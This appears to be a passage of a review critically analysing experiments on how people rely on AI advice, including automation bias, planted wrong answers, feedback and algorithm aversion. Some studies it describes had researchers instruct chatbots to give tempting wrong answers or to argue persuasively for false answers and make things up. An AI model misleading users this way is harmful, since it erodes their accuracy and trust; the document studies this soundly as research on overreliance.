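Solans and colleagues measured reliance as the distance between the recommended cell and the one the player clicked. Players clicked closest to the recommendation when the recommender's accuracy was high. When its accuracy was low, the distance after the first click was close to 16.6 cells, the expected distance between two random points on the map. The researchers conclude that players behaved rationally and largely ignored the poor recommender.

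The distances alone cannot establish this, because they would differ even if nobody read the recommendations. Players look for rich areas, so they will often end up near the high-accuracy recommendations, which point to such areas. Players who have found a good spot will be far from the low-accuracy recommendations, which point to poorer areas. Scores rose with the recommender's accuracy, which is better evidence that players used the advice. We cannot tell how much of the change in distance comes from people adjusting their reliance without a record of where the same players would have clicked unaided.

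In half of the supported conditions, the recommender ignored the cost of drilling in forest, and the researchers told players so. When drilling in forest cost 20 points, players typically scored 74 with this recommender and 75 with one that counted the cost. When it cost 40 points, they scored 71 and 74. So people seem to cope well with an error that follows a known and visible rule, as the theory of mental models predicts. But this was an easy case, because the forest was green on the map and players could avoid it without thinking about the recommender.

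This evidence does not isolate the effect of feedback, since every player in the oil game received it. The restaurant and oil field tasks also differ in many other ways, including the kind of error and how quickly people learn the task. A direct test would hide the yields from half of the players until the end of the map and check whether their reliance still followed the recommender's accuracy. Solans and colleagues caution that professionals rarely see results immediately, citing criminal justice, where the consequences of a decision may take years to appear.

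### What the drillers said afterwards

In an exit survey, players rated eight statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers added up the ratings to measure acceptance of the recommender. Most totals were between 20 and 30 out of 40. High totals were more common at medium and high accuracy, but the medians for the three accuracy levels differed by less than five points. Many players whose clicks suggested they had ignored the recommender still gave it moderate ratings.

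Solans and colleagues infer that users were only partly aware of how inaccurate the recommender was, and warn that people may fail to detect a malfunctioning system in practice. But the survey measures this awareness only roughly. Its statements included that the algorithm works very quickly, which was equally true at every accuracy level, and that the user can count on it to be correct all the time, which was false at every level. Answers to such statements will bring the total scores for different accuracy levels closer together, even among players who know which recommender was better.

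The design may also have blurred the survey answers. The abstract describes accuracy as varying between players, but the methods section lists six possible orders of the accuracy levels, which implies that each player met all three, one per map. If players then filled in a single survey at the end, they were rating a mixture of good and bad recommenders. The finding that stated acceptance followed accuracy less closely than behaviour did is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because part of the gap could come from the survey and part from a distance measure that exaggerates how much behaviour changed.

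### The Diner's Dilemma

An immediate result helps only if it reflects the full consequences of the decision, which it doesn't in the Diner's Dilemma. In this game, three people repeatedly eat together and split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. A player's points depend on the quality of their food divided by what they pay. If all three order hot dogs, each gets 20 points. A player who switches to lobster while the others stay with hot dogs gets 24. If all three order lobster, each gets 13.3.

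Lobster earns the player four or five more points in that round than hot dogs, whatever the others order, so someone who learns only from the latest score will keep ordering it. But if the other diners copy the player's last order, a player who switches from hot dogs to lobster scores four points more in the first round and 6.7 points fewer in every following round than if they had stayed with hot dogs.

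Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, had 529 people play three such games, each of more than 50 rounds, with two simulated diners who mostly copied the player but sometimes deviated. Lobster was the best choice in the first game, because the diners deviated so often, and in the third, because they forgave lobster orders so readily. The hot dog was the best choice in the second game. Players made the best choice in 70% of rounds in the first game, 62% in the third and only 46% in the second. The result for the second game is worse than chance, as one would expect if the immediate points misled players. The game's adviser, the Dining Guru, also did worst in the second game, so that game may have been harder for other reasons too.

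Players could see a recommendation from the Dining Guru by moving the mouse over it. It recommended the best choice in 78% of rounds without added errors and in 60% with the most errors. Players averaged 59%, so even the worst version was about as good as the average player. Yet players followed its advice in only about a third of rounds. Random choices between two dishes would match the advice half the time, so players probably often did not look at it. The restaurant showed Molly's recommendation by default. This difference matters when comparing the two studies, because people can easily underrely on advice they have to ask for.

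Before playing, participants rated how familiar they were with games of this kind, and after a training session they took an 11-question test on how this one worked. People who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test and made fewer good choices. They also reported more trust in the Dining Guru but followed its advice less. Players whose claimed familiarity was one standard deviation above average reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more trust than average, and they followed advice less than average by slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

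Schaffer and colleagues attribute this to illusory superiority, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. On this explanation, the players thought the adviser was good but that they were better. The researchers also suggest that players may have exaggerated their trust out of politeness. Carelessness is a third possibility. Someone who clicks "agree" on most statements will appear familiar with the game and trusting of the adviser, but may do badly on the test and not consult the adviser. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every question, but that would not exclude every careless participant. Claimed familiarity is also an indirect measure of confidence, since a person can know a game well and still expect to lose. Still, the study gives researchers good reason not to identify novices by asking people how much they know.

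In one version, the Dining Guru worked automatically. In the other, players first had to enter their own estimates of how often the other diners matched a hot dog or lobster order. Errors made players follow the advice less only in the version that required estimates. Making the estimates forced players to look at the evidence behind the advice, which may have helped them recognise bad advice. It also took effort, so their lower reliance could partly reflect annoyance with a tool that required work and then kept changing its advice. Explaining the advice with a bar chart of expected points had no general effect on how often players followed it, but raised the rate from about 30% to about 40% among those who claimed the least familiarity.

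### What the diners learned

Players answered the 11 questions again after the last game, so the questions also measured learning. Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*, analysed 529 records from what appears to be the same Diner's Dilemma experiment. The average score rose from 73.5% to 77.3%, so people learned something while they had an adviser.

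Participants learned most with the simplest version, which had no added errors, gave no explanation and asked for no input. Adding errors, the bar chart or the controls for entering estimates reduced how much they learned. Rodriguez and colleagues had predicted that an error-prone adviser would teach people more by making them think for themselves. They suggest that people instead learned less from it because it changed its recommendation almost every round, which made it hard to work out a strategy, whereas the accurate version soon settled on one dish.

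These effects were small, about half a standard deviation at most. The paper describes them as false beliefs caused by the features, but the figures compare each version with the simplest one, so a difference could reflect a smaller gain rather than a false belief. Everyone in the experiment played with an adviser, so it cannot show whether having one helped or hindered learning.

The result is hard to reconcile with the restaurant study, where explanations seemed to improve later performance, but the two studies used very different explanations. The subgoals in the restaurant study tied an action to a meal on the player's order list. The bar chart in the Diner's Dilemma showed the expected points for each dish, and a player could read it without learning why one dish scored higher. The studies also measured different outcomes. Das and colleagues had people play another game unaided, while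 several of the questions in the Diner's Dilemma test were only about the price or quality of a dish, and a player could forget a dish's price and still know when to order it.

### When the result comes late and there are two advisers

At the other extreme from the oil game, players must act several times before they find out how well they did. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decides how many of five aircraft to send to attack the enemy carrier and how many to use to defend their own. One AI adviser recommends a number for attack and another recommends a number for defence. An aircraft stays active for up to two minutes after launch, so the effects of one decision overlap with those of the next. The screen shows a running score,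 but players cannot tell from it which of their decisions raised or lowered it.

Players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one. They often failed to identify the decisions that had gone wrong, and tended to blame one of the two advisers, not necessarily the one at fault. Their changes therefore had little to do with the causes of the poor result. This problem differs from those in the oil game and the Diner's Dilemma, because the players knew that something had failed and were willing to adjust their reliance, but misjudged what to change. Similarly, after a late dinner, a cook with a single recommender might stop following its advice on fish when the real mistake was starting the broth too early.

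The study is small, with only 26 people in the analysis, all of whom described themselves as video game players. The researchers also used the poorly trained advisers only in the easy games and the well-trained ones only in the medium and hard games. A player could therefore win with bad advice because the enemy was weak, or lose with good advice because the enemy was strong. This makes it harder to tell whether the advice or the enemy caused a result than if the two had varied independently. Even a player who sensibly judged the advisers by the final score could have come to trust the worse ones more.

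## Experiments with planted wrong answers

In most experiments on wrong advice, people answer a series of separate questions, and the experimenter, who knows the right answers, makes some of the advice wrong. One answer doesn't affect the next, so researchers can match each mistake to the advice that came with it. A control group answers the same questions without advice, which shows how many people would have been wrong anyway.

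Some researchers write the wrong advice themselves, some instruct a chatbot to give it, and others pick questions that a real system gets wrong. The last method produces realistic errors, but those questions are often hard for people too.

### A simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times in total.

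Half of the students had the aid. It gave a correct prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students could therefore have caught every error by looking at another part of the screen.

| Events | Number | Right responses with the aid | Right responses without the aid |
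|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is an inference from the totals. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

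Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave five more right responses than students without it, because they gained more from the 88 correct prompts than they lost on the 12 failures. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's summary, that people without the aid outperformed people with it, is true only of the 12 planted events.

These students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right. The true figure for both was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Limited attention is a more likely cause, since the joystick needed constant attention and a gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists other explanations from Skitka's team, including that people make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and that they treat the computer as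 an authority. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle that a character drives. Participants could always decline to answer. They had much less to check the advice against than the students in the cockpit, who could have checked every instruction.

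The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants in experiment 1a could ask the live model each question, though it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the later experiments, participants saw one of three saved answers from the model. In experiment 4, the answer appeared without their asking. Those who were paid for accuracy gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

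| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

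In every comparison, people with access to AI almost stopped declining to answer. The four outcomes of following or overriding right or wrong advice don't capture this change, which matters because someone who admits they don't know may go on to ask a person who does.

Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. This 18-point drop means that the advice kept people from giving right answers they would have given alone. If it had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the share of right answers would not have changed.

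Even 9.2% probably overstates how often people resisted the advice. One of the three saved answers about the turtle was "green", which the researchers accepted as correct. Another saved answer described a football team's uniform as white with blue trim, and the researchers accepted "white" for that question. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6%, or 11% if they shortened the uniform answer to "white".

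In Experiment 2, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Unpaid people without AI gave an average rating of 30 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Unpaid people with AI gave an average rating of 76 and were right 10% of the time.

Participants overestimated the chance that the AI was right, but given that estimate, answering was a reasonable choice. A person who does not know what colour the turtle is, and who has usually had good answers from chatbots, has some reason to accept the AI's answer. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable. But the participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the questions. When the researchers tried three leading models on the same six questions, all three failed on the vehicle but often got the others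 right.

### What payment changed

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%, so the paid participants with AI answered far too often. In experiment 3, they got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, and declined to answer 8%, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions. Without AI, the average loss was about 3 cents.

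Payment did reduce the number of questions on which people consulted the AI, from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in experiment 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in experiment 3. It also raised the share of right answers among people with AI by five to seven points in all three experiments. People in experiment 4 could not avoid seeing the advice, so their gain must have come from disregarding it.

Paid participants might also have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But if many had searched the web, payment should also have raised accuracy among people without AI in experiments 3 and 4, and it did not. More likely, some people with AI had a right answer in mind and trusted it more once money depended on it. This supports the theory that people follow wrong advice partly to save effort. But payment raised their accuracy only slightly, and they remained less accurate than people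 without AI, perhaps because 10 cents is a weak incentive or because most of them had no better answer to give.

Showing the advice automatically made little difference to how often people declined questions. The unpaid group in experiment 4, which saw the advice automatically, declined 1% of questions, and the matching group in experiment 3, which had to ask for it, declined 2%. This is unsurprising, since unpaid people who had to ask for the advice did so on about nine questions in ten.

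### Puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. People can solve these puzzles by thinking, but the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. For example, suppose a pot and its lid cost $11 together and the pot costs $10 more than the lid. Many people will answer that the lid costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

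A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

When people consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They consulted it on about 54% of the questions where it was set to be right and 53% of those where it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions where it was set to be wrong.

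The 79.8% also overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached its wrong answer unaided. People without the chatbot were right on 45.8% of questions. Those with access to it were right on 71.0% when it was set to be right and on 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, which is about 14 percentage points lower than without it. Both figures include questions on which people did not consult the chatbot.

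Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer without examining it. They count every wrong answer that a person followed as surrender. This will include cases where the person thought about the puzzle, made the same mistake as the chatbot and took its answer as confirmation. As in the film experiments, access raised confidence, in this case from 65 to 77 out of 100. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the rest.

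Across the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of cases. They rejected its answer and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in 7.1%. People who rejected a wrong answer therefore found the right one about 74% of the time, well above the 40% assumed in the invented 100-step example. Rejecting bad advice helps more on a puzzle than on a cooking task with several plausible next steps.

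In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question reduced unaided accuracy from 47% to 33% but did not clearly change how selectively people followed the chatbot. The third experiment combined a payment of 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer with immediate feedback on whether the answer was right. With both, people who had consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

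| Third experiment | Right without the chatbot | Right with a faulty chatbot | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42% | 31% | 12 |
| Payment and feedback | 64% | 46% | 19 |

However, payment and feedback did not reduce the damage from wrong advice. They improved accuracy with a faulty chatbot but improved unaided accuracy more, so the gap between the two widened. The unaided figures come from one question per person, so the size of the change is uncertain. It is also unclear whether payment or feedback helped, because the same people got both.

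### Whether expertise protects

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers recruited online. After a short training module, each participant judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Praise counted as effective if it was specific and credited the student's effort, so "good job" did not qualify. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not, and the researchers chose the examples so that 16 out of every 20 labels were right. Each participant also judged 20 examples without labels.

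| | Tutors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, on examples the AI got wrong, no label shown | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong, on such examples, label shown (overreliance) | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong, on examples the AI got right, no label shown | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong, on such examples, label shown (underreliance) | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Right overall, no label shown | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right overall, label shown | 70.3% | 74.2% |

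With labels alone, the tutors followed 66% of the wrong labels and the crowd workers followed 75.5%. Without labels, both groups were wrong on more than half of these examples, so most of what the study counts as overreliance would have happened anyway. The wrong labels raised the error rate by 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the crowd workers. Both groups made about twice as many mistakes on these examples as on the rest. Such shared errors make agreement a poor guide to accuracy.

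The tutors followed fewer of the wrong labels than the crowd workers did, but also fewer of the right ones. The tutors followed right labels 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the crowd workers 11 points more often. So the two groups were about equally good at telling right labels from wrong, and the tutors were less willing to follow any label. In every 20 examples, their caution prevented 0.4 of a mistake on wrong labels and caused 1.2 on right ones. If both groups kept the same habits, the tutors would make fewer mistakes than the crowd workers only with an AI system that was right less than about 57% of the time.

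These results are only weak evidence that expertise fails to protect people, because the tutors, despite their experience, were no better than the crowd workers at judging praise unaided. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), so age could explain some of the difference in caution. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers. Skill at the task may therefore protect people even if experience in the job does not.

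### From susceptibility to harm

Experiments with planted errors measure how likely people are to follow wrong advice once they receive it. The harm done in ordinary use also depends on how often the advice is wrong, how often people consult it, whether they would have been right without it and how serious the mistakes are. The error rate is the most important of these, and the experimenter sets it, sometimes making half or nearly all of the answers wrong.

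Shaw and Nave's first experiment can illustrate how people may be highly susceptible to wrong advice and still be much better off with the system. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 when the chatbot was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, access would raise their accuracy by about 23 points overall, and wrong advice would cause fewer than one extra error per 100 answers. Access would improve overall accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

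Susceptibility may change when errors become rarer, though, since theory predicts that people miss a larger share of rare errors. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. A single session of six or seven questions also gives people little chance to learn a system's record.

Planted errors can also be harder to spot than many real ones. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, for example, gave the wrong answers that people find most tempting. Paid participants in the film experiments could lose at most 60 cents, whereas someone making a medical or financial decision may check more carefully or have less time to check. Experiments with planted errors can show that a warning or a payment changes how people respond to wrong advice, but not how many people a system misleads in a year.

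### When the pair does worse than the better of the two

A stricter test compares people who have advice with whichever does better alone, the people or the system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) did this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites it and a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues for the finding that, when the system is more accurate than the person, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. Researchers have found this pattern in baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews.

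The experiments with planted errors allow the same comparison. For the cockpit, "advice alone" in the table means following the aid's advice and doing nothing when it gives none.

| Experiment | People alone | Advice alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, cockpit events | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid groups | 28% | 6–11% | 9% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 46% | about 50% | about 51% |
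| Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback | 64% | about 50% | 63% |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Chen and colleagues, crowd workers | 71% | 80% | 74% |

The tutoring results fit the pattern, as does the 2026 experiment on used-car prices by Mishra and colleagues, in which people fell 11 points short of the advice. In the film experiments, people alone did better than the advice, and receiving it lowered their performance almost to its level. In the cockpit and first puzzle experiments, people with advice did about as well as the advice alone or slightly better, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

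In-Mind attributes the losses mainly to people's wish to contribute, but also says they underestimate AI systems and trust human judgment more. The cockpit students underestimated their aid, yet they performed as well as it would have alone. A simpler explanation is that people lose accuracy whenever they override a good system without being able to tell when it is wrong. For every 20 examples, the crowd workers in the tutoring study gained one right answer by rejecting wrong labels and lost two by rejecting right ones. The cockpit students had accurate gauges to check against, and most people who rejected a wrong puzzle answer could work out the right one. The tutors and crowd workers had only their own judgment, which was wrong more than half the time on the examples where they needed it.

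## Experiments over repeated encounters

Most of the experiments with planted wrong answers gave people little chance to learn how often their adviser was wrong. People who use the same adviser repeatedly could learn this, provided they find out about its mistakes.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed five questions, one after another, with the same adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers chose hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to that size. Participants in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing.

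The adviser was a language model, except in part of experiment 4, where some people had a human adviser. The researchers assigned the model an answer to each question, told it to argue for that answer as effectively as possible and allowed it to make things up. Participants exchanged messages with it for up to five minutes and then answered the question again. The first four conversations established the adviser's record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two and an unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

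| Experiment and adviser | People | Told the right answers | Original answer to fifth question | Switched, helpful | Switched, mixed | Switched, unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | 123 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | 128 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | 106 | Yes | Sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | 97 | No | Sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
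| 3, one-line hint | 103 | Yes | Sure and right | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | 114 | No | Sure and right | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, language model | 140 | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | 123 | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | – |

In experiment 1, people saw the right answer after every conversation, and their reliance followed the adviser's record. But after an adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 61% still switched to its answer on the fifth question. They had little confidence in their own answer to that question (21 out of 100 on average), which makes switching more reasonable, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have switched by chance. A novice who began with a strong belief in the adviser could also sensibly follow it after four errors, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

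Experiment 2 was identical except that nobody learned the right answers. About nine people in ten switched, whether the adviser had been right four times or wrong four times.

### A good record and a wrong answer

Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with 420 people, assigning feedback at random. The test was also harder because the fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 out of 100 on average), and the adviser always gave a wrong answer to it. With feedback, 67% gave in to the helpful adviser and 21% to the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

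These percentages are therefore rates of overreliance, and feedback raised the rate for the helpful adviser. People who had seen this adviser proved right four times gave up a correct answer far more often than people who had talked to it without learning the results. Averaged over the two advisers, overreliance was 44% with feedback and 43% without. Feedback improved calibration by making people more wary of the bad adviser and less wary of the helpful one, but it did not improve discrimination, because it did not help people notice that the helpful adviser was now wrong.

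In ordinary use this would usually do more good than harm, because an adviser with a good record is mostly right. The experiment shows only the harm, because the helpful adviser's fifth answer was always false.

### Why a bad record went unnoticed

The choice of introductory questions may largely explain why participants failed to learn without feedback. For each participant, the researchers used the two correct answers and the two wrong answers given with the most confidence (in experiment 4, they drew from the top three of each). Every adviser, whatever its accuracy, agreed with the participant on two of the four. This may have put every participant in the position of the guessing user in the agreement formula, who agrees with any adviser 50% of the time and so learns nothing from agreement. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the design could have blocked learning from agreement, though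 they do not use the formula.

Weighting agreement by confidence would not have helped participants either, because they were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. Someone who consults a chatbot about a field they partly know can judge it better, because it will eventually contradict a fact they are rightly sure of. The result without feedback therefore applies best to true novices and to questions that mislead people, as these did: 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

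Participants had one other clue, the quality of the adviser's arguments. In the introductory conversations of experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, 83% accepted the helpful adviser's true answers and 53% accepted the unhelpful adviser's false ones. People rejected many of the false answers but still followed the same adviser on the fifth question as readily as anyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Users can therefore show some discrimination between true and false advice while their trust in the adviser remains badly calibrated.

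This resistance to falsehoods was stronger when people were more confident in their original answer. Pooling all four experiments, the researchers estimate that true answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones when people were 90% confident, and about one point more persuasive when they were 50% confident. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowing more physics, logic or probability were not.

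### Hints and human advisers

Some participants in experiment 3 saw one line naming an answer as correct, without reasons, instead of having a conversation. Far fewer people followed these hints (17% against 42% for conversations, over all conditions). With feedback, however, they followed helpful hints more often than unhelpful ones, and the source's track record did not have a clearly smaller effect than in conversations. People can evidently learn how much to rely on a source without conversing with it. The language model's arguments then seem to persuade people separately from this learning, even when the answer is false.

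Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Over all five questions, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including questions on which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

The human advisers were other online participants, so this result does not show that people prefer machines to human experts. The researchers also told them which answer to argue for, and in 48% of conversations it was not the answer they had given themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the language model's. When they argued for a true answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the language model. When the fifth answer was false, the language model persuaded 63%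 of people and the human advisers persuaded 33%.

A good record helped only the language model. On the fifth question, people followed the model 90% of the time if its earlier advice had been helpful and 55% if it had been mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People may expect software to be more consistent than a person, or the human advisers may have explained even their correct answers too poorly to get much credit for them.

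A good record seems to have increased people's reliance on a helpful language model, although Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and is lost with evidence of errors, rather than built up through successes. Their planned comparison supports their conclusion, since reliance on the helpful model rose only from 83% on the first question to 90% on the last. But more of the first answers were true, which made them easier to accept. When the researchers compared questions with equal shares of true and false answers, reliance rose from 74% to 90%.

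Participants were not paid for accuracy, and all the conversations took place in one session. Five short exchanges with an adviser instructed to persuade differ greatly from months of use, in which errors are accidental and users may encounter hundreds of them.

### Errors that only some users can see

Users who know enough about a subject can recognise wrong answers without outside feedback. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, compared 56 novices with 55 people who had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. All of them saw the same 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name supposedly from an image classifier. Nineteen of the names were right and 21 were wrong. Half of each group saw all the right names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Participants had to judge the names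 for themselves, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

The order of right and wrong names made no significant difference to the novices, who kept trusting the system and greatly overestimated its accuracy. Experienced participants who saw the right names first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong names first began with low trust, which rose only slightly even though every name in the second half was right.

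Nourani and colleagues attribute the experienced group's results to first impressions, partly because average trust over the eight ratings was higher when the right names came first. But this would happen even without a lasting first impression. If someone's trust always equalled the share of right names so far, it would average about 80% over the eight ratings when the right names came first and 17% when the wrong names came first, and it would end at 47.5% in both cases.

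Participants' final estimates of the system's accuracy are better evidence. Experienced people who had seen the right names first estimated a higher accuracy than those who had seen the wrong ones first, though both groups had by then seen the same 40 names. On a longer trust questionnaire, also given at the end, the effect of order was just short of significant (p = 0.055). First impressions probably last among people who can spot errors, but this experiment leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

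First impressions may still affect novices, even though the novices' trust stayed steady in this study. They may not have noticed when the errors began or stopped, and Nourani and colleagues expect that novices able to judge errors might respond as the experienced group did. An expert had also highlighted the parts of each photograph that identify the animal, which may have made wrong names look well founded. Participants made no decisions with the system's help, so the results concern trust and not reliance.

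### The claim that people abandon algorithms

The finding that novices keep trusting a poor system seems to contradict the well-known claim that people give up on algorithms once they see them make mistakes. That claim comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 people in all.

In the first study, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Before the main task, one group practised on 15 students and saw the true result each time. A second group saw a statistical model's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's, with one choice covering all of the next 10 students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

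The model outperformed people in every study. Yet participants who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. In one study, the human alternative was another participant, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain this. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

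Some loss of confidence is reasonable for anyone who expected near-perfect predictions and then saw the model make errors. People who saw only the model's results also had no way of knowing that their own predictions were worse. The strongest evidence for aversion comes from people who saw both sets of results and could compare them.

The task also made errors unusually easy to see. A prediction of a student's exact percentile is nearly always off by some amount, so people who watched the model saw it miss repeatedly. An error in a recipe step is harder to spot, and a novice cook may never learn of it. Outside the laboratory, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors. The survey does not establish that the other firms avoided algorithms because they had seen them make mistakes.

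### When seeing results increases reliance

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) found the opposite overall effect in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. In two experiments, 1,511 people estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples alone, two of them for practice. They then saw an AI system's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. Half of the participants learned after each revision whether the couple had matched. The system classified about 79% of couples correctly in tests, and its estimates were more accurate on average than the participants'.

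The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the AI's estimate that a person moves:

Weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If a person's first estimate is 40% and the AI's estimate is 80%, a final answer of 60% gives a weight of 0.5, and copying the AI gives 1. A final answer of 90% goes past the advice and gives 1.25. A final answer of 30% moves away from the advice and gives −0.25.

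Feedback raised the average weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. People saw the AI make mistakes and relied on it more, presumably because they also saw that it was usually right. They could decide for each couple how far to move toward the AI's advice, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues required people to accept or reject a model permanently. That difference may explain some of the conflict between the two findings.

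The extra reliance improved accuracy only slightly. Errors fell by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, they fell by a third as much, which was not statistically significant. Feedback also made people's use of the advice more extreme. The share of estimates that overshot the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that contradicted it rose from 3% to 7%.

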